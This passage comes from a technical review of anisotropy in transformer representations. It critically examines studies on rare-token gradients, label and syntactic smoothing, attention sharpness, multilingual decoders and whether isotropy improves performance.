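where η is the step size and the target tₖ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The correct token's vector moves towards h, and all the others move away from it.

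A rare token is almost never the correct one, so training moves its vector away from nearly every hidden vector h. Suppose the model gives a rare token a probability of 0.1 at each of two steps, with a learning rate η of 1. If the hidden vectors are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the two steps move the token's vector by (−0.2, 0). If they are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), the two steps cancel. When hidden vectors share a direction, training therefore pushes all rare tokens' vectors in the opposite direction. Gao, He and colleagues proposed this account in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019). It resembles Mimno and Thompson's explanation of the skip-gram cone. BERT and GPT-2 use the same token vectors for input and output, so the push also reaches layer 0.

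The account explains how a cone grows better than how one begins, because it assumes that the hidden vectors already share a direction. A tight cluster of rare tokens would also barely raise the average similarity B, because B is computed from tokens sampled from running text, where rare tokens hardly appear.

Another problem is that plain gradient descent would not move the average output vector. The probabilities and the targets both add up to 1, so the changes to all the output vectors in a step add up to zero. But language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of past gradients. Rare tokens have tiny gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps relative to those of common tokens, and the changes no longer add up to zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces anisotropy to Adam.

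An experiment that changed the training targets supports part of the rare-token account. In *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues trained an eight-layer version of RoBERTa on about 10 million tokens. In some runs they used label smoothing, which moves part of the target from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the others. A rare token then has a small positive target, and the push on its vector reverses once its probability falls below that target. Moving 20 per cent of the target lowered the average cosine similarity over all layers from 0.513 to 0.402.

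Their own method, syntactic smoothing, gives most of the redistributed target probability to tokens with a similar mix of parts of speech. "Blind" occurs as a noun, verb, adjective and adverb, so it shares its training signal with many tokens, while "the" shares with very few. The strongest version initially redistributed 80 per cent of the target probability, reduced this to zero during training, and ended with an average cosine similarity of 0.310.

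Diehl Martinez and colleagues intervened in training, so their result is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. It isn't conclusive about the role of rare tokens, because smoothing also changes the targets for common tokens. An average of 0.310 is still far above zero, so something else must contribute.

They also report that anisotropy correlates with frequency bias, a model's tendency to prefer an ungrammatical sentence because its words are more common. The correlation was 0.73 over checkpoints from the second half of training, but successive checkpoints of one model are not independent. For the seven smoothed models at the end of training, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.16, so the link seems weaker than 0.73 would suggest.

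### Characters, sound and images

Rare tokens don't seem to be the whole cause. If they were, models that work with characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic, but Godey and colleagues found a high average cosine in at least one layer of every such model they measured: CharacterBERT, MANTa-LM, ByT5 and two versions of CANINE.

CharacterBERT and one version of CANINE still learn to predict words or pieces of words, so training could push rare ones away as before. The other three models both read and predict characters or bytes, and their averages seemed to be even higher. This suggests that a large vocabulary of rare words isn't the only cause. Frequency could still play a part, because some characters and bytes are much rarer than others.

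Some speech and image models are anisotropic even though they don't take words as input. In the three speech models that Godey and colleagues tested (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper), every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. The image transformers varied more. BEiT and DeiT were clearly anisotropic in some layers, but ViT had a low average cosine in every layer and MiT appeared to be isotropic.

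For comparison, Godey and colleagues tested image networks built on convolution, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. All except ResNet-50 were isotropic, and ResNet-50's average cosine similarity fell in its deeper layers. Some of these networks use batch normalisation, which removes the mean and so would hide a cone, but ConvNeXt doesn't use it and was still isotropic. The contrast with transformers suggests that attention contributes to the cone, although the two families differ in many other ways.

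Two versions of a paper by Godey and colleagues give different results on whether a longer mean vector goes with a higher average cosine in image models. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), the earlier version, reports the relation for some convolutional networks but not for transformers. The 2024 version reports roughly the opposite. The test has little power because it uses one data point per layer, so neither result should carry much weight.

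### Queries, keys and sharp attention

Godey and colleagues suspect that anisotropy helps attention to focus. Each attention head turns the vector at every position into a query and a key. The score for a query and a key is their inner product divided by a constant, and the softmax turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1. Attention is focused when a few positions have most of the weight.

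The first experiment used a single BERT-style layer with random starting weights. The input was 16 sequences of 512 random token vectors, with the same random vector added to every token vector to create an artificial cone. The layer's output had a slightly higher average cosine than its input, however long the added vector was. Attention also became sharper as the added vector got longer, though the effect was small when it was short.

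An untrained layer therefore tends slightly towards anisotropy, even without training text or rare tokens. This fits the suggestion that a cone can be a by-product of the architecture, but a slight increase in one random layer is weak evidence of how large the effect is in a trained model.

Godey and colleagues then followed queries and keys through training, using saved checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models. In almost every head, the mean query and the mean key came to lie along the same line, pointing the same way in the first layers and opposite ways in the last. In one head plotted in the paper, the movement in opposite directions began only after 8 per cent of training. Attention became sharper in all layers over the same period. On their account, training favours sharp attention, which is easier to achieve when queries and keys drift along a common line.

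The alignment of the means cannot sharpen attention by itself. Write a query as q = q̄ + a, where q̄ is the mean query, and the key at position j as kⱼ = k̄ + bⱼ, where k̄ is the mean key. The score (leaving out the constant) is

q · kⱼ = q · k̄ + q̄ · bⱼ + a · bⱼ.

The first term is the same for every position j, and adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax weights. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and so do scores of 101, 102 and 103. The mean key therefore has no effect on the weights, whatever its direction.

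A long mean query can sharpen attention because the term q̄ · bⱼ favours the same positions for every query. This would suit an attention sink such as GPT-2's first position. It also explains why attention in the untrained layer sharpened when a common vector was added to the inputs, which lengthens the mean query. Query drift is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the growing inner product between the mean query and the mean key is not evidence for it.

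The pattern across layers doesn't fit very well either. Attention in MultiBERT stayed sharper in the first layers than in the last, whereas BERT's average cosine is generally higher in later layers. If sharp attention were the main cause of the cone, we would expect the average cosine to be higher in earlier layers, unless the effect accumulates from layer to layer.

In their list of limitations, Godey and colleagues say that they correlate factors but don't identify causes, and that they haven't proved that sharp attention needs anisotropic queries and keys.

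### "Inherent" and "not inherent"

The 2024 paper is called *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. In the same year, Machina and Mercer published *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, which identifies the larger Pythia models, a family of openly released decoders, as isotropic. (A decoder, in this sense, is a model like GPT-2 that reads from left to right and predicts the next token.)

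If "inherent" means that every transformer must have anisotropic hidden vectors, one counterexample refutes the claim. The Pythia models would be one, but Godey and colleagues had already found one in MiT. CvT, which they list among the convolutional networks, is probably another, because it combines convolution with a transformer. Their conclusion, that anisotropy affects transformers "almost systematically", is accordingly milder than their title.

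Their stronger claim concerns queries and keys inside attention heads. These can be anisotropic even when a model's hidden vectors are isotropic, because each head applies its own transformation to those vectors and can add its own constant. Isotropic hidden vectors in Pythia therefore don't refute the claim. The two titles contradict each other only when read broadly, and in that case Machina and Mercer are right.

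### Frequency and the directions of learning

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the geometry of training. They assume that in any small neighbourhood, token vectors lie near a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. The tangent directions at a point lie in the flat surface that just touches the curved one there. Samples very close to that point show little of the curvature, just as a small field looks flat although the Earth is round. On this account, frequent tokens stay close to their central position, so the model mostly learns flat, low-dimensional structure.

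Bernas and colleagues tested the claim about frequency by tracking each token's input vector across saved checkpoints, starting after the first phase of training, and measuring its average distance from the centre of its own path. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 decoders, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so frequent tokens tended to move less. In EuroBERT, which learns to predict hidden words, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. They treat EuroBERT as a weaker instance of the same pattern and suggest that its high masking rate and balanced mix of languages might be responsible. But the larger model's correlation has the wrong sign, and the small shifts they cite in the shortest and longest distances are weak support.

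The distances are also not adjusted for vector length. Bernas and colleagues cite earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors, and a shorter vector tends to move less even if it changes by the same proportion. Dividing each distance by the vector's length would show how much of the correlation is explained by length.

Their main experiment examines gradients, which determine how training changes a model. They estimated a small set of tangent directions from the models' internal vectors during training, then compared them with the same number of directions at right angles to the surface. The tangent directions had unusually large gradients and accounted for a much larger share of the gradients' unevenness. Training seems to amplify a few directions that are already prominent. But this is mainly an account of unequal variance, because strong gradients along a few directions produce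 a common mean only if they keep pointing the same way.

### The cone in later models

High average cosines are at least as common in later decoders as in the 2019 models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They fed in 1,012 sentences in each of ten languages and averaged the cosines of 5,000 random pairs of vectors in each layer. They report that the average exceeds 0.85 at mid-depth in every model, but they also report a dip to 0.57 in the middle of XGLM-4.5B, so the 0.85 claim can't apply to all of that model's middle layers.

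The next table shows one or two models per family, each at the layer where it shares vectors most between languages. The third column gives the number of principal components that account for 98 per cent of the variance. The transfer score is the average result on five tasks in other languages after fine-tuning on English.

| Model | Average cosine | Components | Width | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
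| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 1,024 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 4,096 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 2,048 | 0.65 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B are the clearest example so far of models with the same average cosine but very different distributions of variance. OPT's vectors vary along thousands of directions around a mean far from the origin, while nearly all of Qwen3's variance lies along two directions, or possibly one, since the method never reports fewer than two.

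Differences in vector length may explain Qwen3's result. With an average cosine of 0.99, only about 1 per cent of a typical vector's squared length lies off the cone's axis. If the standard deviation of the lengths is about equal to their mean, variance along the axis makes up about 98 per cent of the total. A few tokens with extremely long vectors, which are common in recent models, could produce that much variation. Repeating the measurement without those tokens would test whether they do.

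In the BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, the average cosine rises quickly after the input layer, stays high for most of the network and drops sharply in the last two layers. The 2019 finding that cones get narrower in higher layers therefore holds for these models' first layers but not their last ones. In GPT-2, the average is instead highest in the last layer. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) also found that anisotropy peaks in the middle layers of decoders, whereas it varies less across the layers of encoders such as BERT. They measured the share of variance along the strongest direction, which is a different property from B.

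The older pattern, in which higher layers have narrower cones, does hold for several encoders, but it is not a general rule for transformers. In the small RoBERTa that Diehl Martinez and colleagues trained, earlier layers had lower average cosines. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, found the strongest anisotropy in the last layers of XLSR-53, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 53 languages.

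### Measures that fail in anisotropic models

Holmström and colleagues asked which of four measures best reflects how far a model shares its vectors between languages. One measure keeps only the directions that hold 98 per cent of the variance, fits a cloud of points to each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 on this measure, which looks like extensive sharing.

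A further test showed that the score was misleading. A classifier given only the two retained directions in Qwen3's middle layers identified a token's language no better than chance, while one given only the discarded directions was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The vectors still contained information about language, but the measure left it out. The measure also gave XGLM-4.5B and OPT-6.7B the same score of 0.03, although XGLM transferred much better to other languages.

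Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of distances between sentences in two languages. Across the 21 models, its rank correlation with the transfer score was only 0.14. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the shared direction of the cone, but that can't be right as it stands, because their formula for CKA subtracts the mean first. Unequal variance is a more likely cause, since CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the largest variance.

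The measure that correlated best with the transfer score, at 0.90, is based on how many other languages appear among each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Subtracting the common mean had almost no effect on this measure, even with average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99. Its highest value changed by at most 0.010 in any model. When Holmström and colleagues averaged each sentence's vectors before looking for neighbours, subtracting the mean changed the value by up to 0.127. Averaging raises cosines further, which probably makes the common direction affect the choice of neighbours more.

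### Whether isotropy improves a model

Ethayarajh proposed in 2019 that penalising anisotropy during training might improve contextual models, because more isotropic static embeddings had done better on some tests. Whether this works seems to depend on how one uses the vectors.

Correcting for the cone can help when a task relies directly on cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising the vectors improved agreement with human ratings in most layers. Holmström and colleagues cite work on multilingual models in which making the vectors more isotropic after training improved comparisons of meaning between languages.

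A trained classifier has less to gain. A linear classifier computes a score w · v + c from a vector v, with weights w and a constant c. With v split into the common mean μ and a residual r, the score is

w · r + (w · μ + c).

The common mean only changes the classifier's constant term, which training can set to any value. Removing the mean therefore gives the classifier no new information, although it might make training easier.

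Experimental results are mostly consistent with this reasoning. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models*, tested existing methods for making transformers more isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, found that anisotropy had little effect on how well texts cluster by topic. Clustering doesn't use a trained classifier, but subtracting the mean from every vector doesn't change the distances between them either.

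In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) adjusted isotropy during fine-tuning and found that making the vectors less isotropic can improve results. This contradicts the general idea that isotropy is good for models. But their measure builds on IsoScore, so the finding concerns unequal variance across dimensions, and they didn't directly test a penalty on the average cosine.

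The speech study by Rosina Fernandez and colleagues suggests that even raw cosines can remain useful in a cone. They searched 1,000 Spanish recordings for 30 words, using 300 spoken examples as queries. They compared each query with each recording using an alignment method based on the cosines between short slices of sound. With the best layer of XLSR-53, 54.7 per cent of the top ten results contained the word, compared with 16.8 per cent for a standard set of 13 acoustic features. Each query's source recording was among the 1,000, which inflates both figures somewhat.

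The search also worked in the last layers, where nearly all cosines are alike, because small differences between them are enough for ranking. But Rosina Fernandez and colleagues didn't repeat the search after subtracting the mean, so the experiment doesn't show that the cone is harmless.

The syntactic-smoothing study comes closest to testing the 2019 proposal, because it lowered the average cosine during training from scratch, though by changing the targets and not by adding an explicit penalty. The table gives results for grammar (BLiMP, in which the model chooses the grammatical sentence of a pair) and for four tasks after fine-tuning: judging grammar (CoLA), classifying opinions (SST-2), and two kinds of sentence inference (MNLI and QNLI). "Low", "mid" and "high" mean that 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the target went to other tokens, and "paced" means that this share fell to zero during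 training.

| Training | Average cosine | BLiMP | CoLA | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.513 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 82.9 | 69.6 | 79.7 |
| Label smoothing, low | 0.402 | 73.2 | 70.7 | 84.0 | 70.1 | 80.0 |
| Label smoothing, mid | 0.403 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 79.4 |
| Syntactic, low | 0.397 | 73.2 | 70.7 | 84.9 | 69.7 | 79.2 |
| Syntactic, mid | 0.338 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 67.2 | 79.4 |
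| Syntactic, paced low | 0.399 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 80.4 |
| Syntactic, paced mid | 0.345 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 84.0 | 68.2 | 78.9 |
| Syntactic, paced high | 0.310 | 72.2 | 70.5 | 83.7 | 67.7 | 79.1 |

All the smoothed models did slightly better than the standard one on BLiMP, but lower average cosines didn't consistently bring larger gains. Across the four fine-tuned tasks, the standard model averages 75.9 and the least anisotropic one 75.3. Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that smoothing causes no substantial loss, which is fair for most of the tasks. On MNLI, though, the three models with the lowest average cosines have the three lowest scores, 1.4 to 2.4 points below the standard model.

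The smoothing itself may have lowered the MNLI scores, since it gives the model a less precise training signal. The average cosine fell by up to 40 per cent, but performance on the fine-tuned tasks did not improve overall. The gain predicted in 2019 did not appear, at least for a small encoder trained on 10 million tokens.
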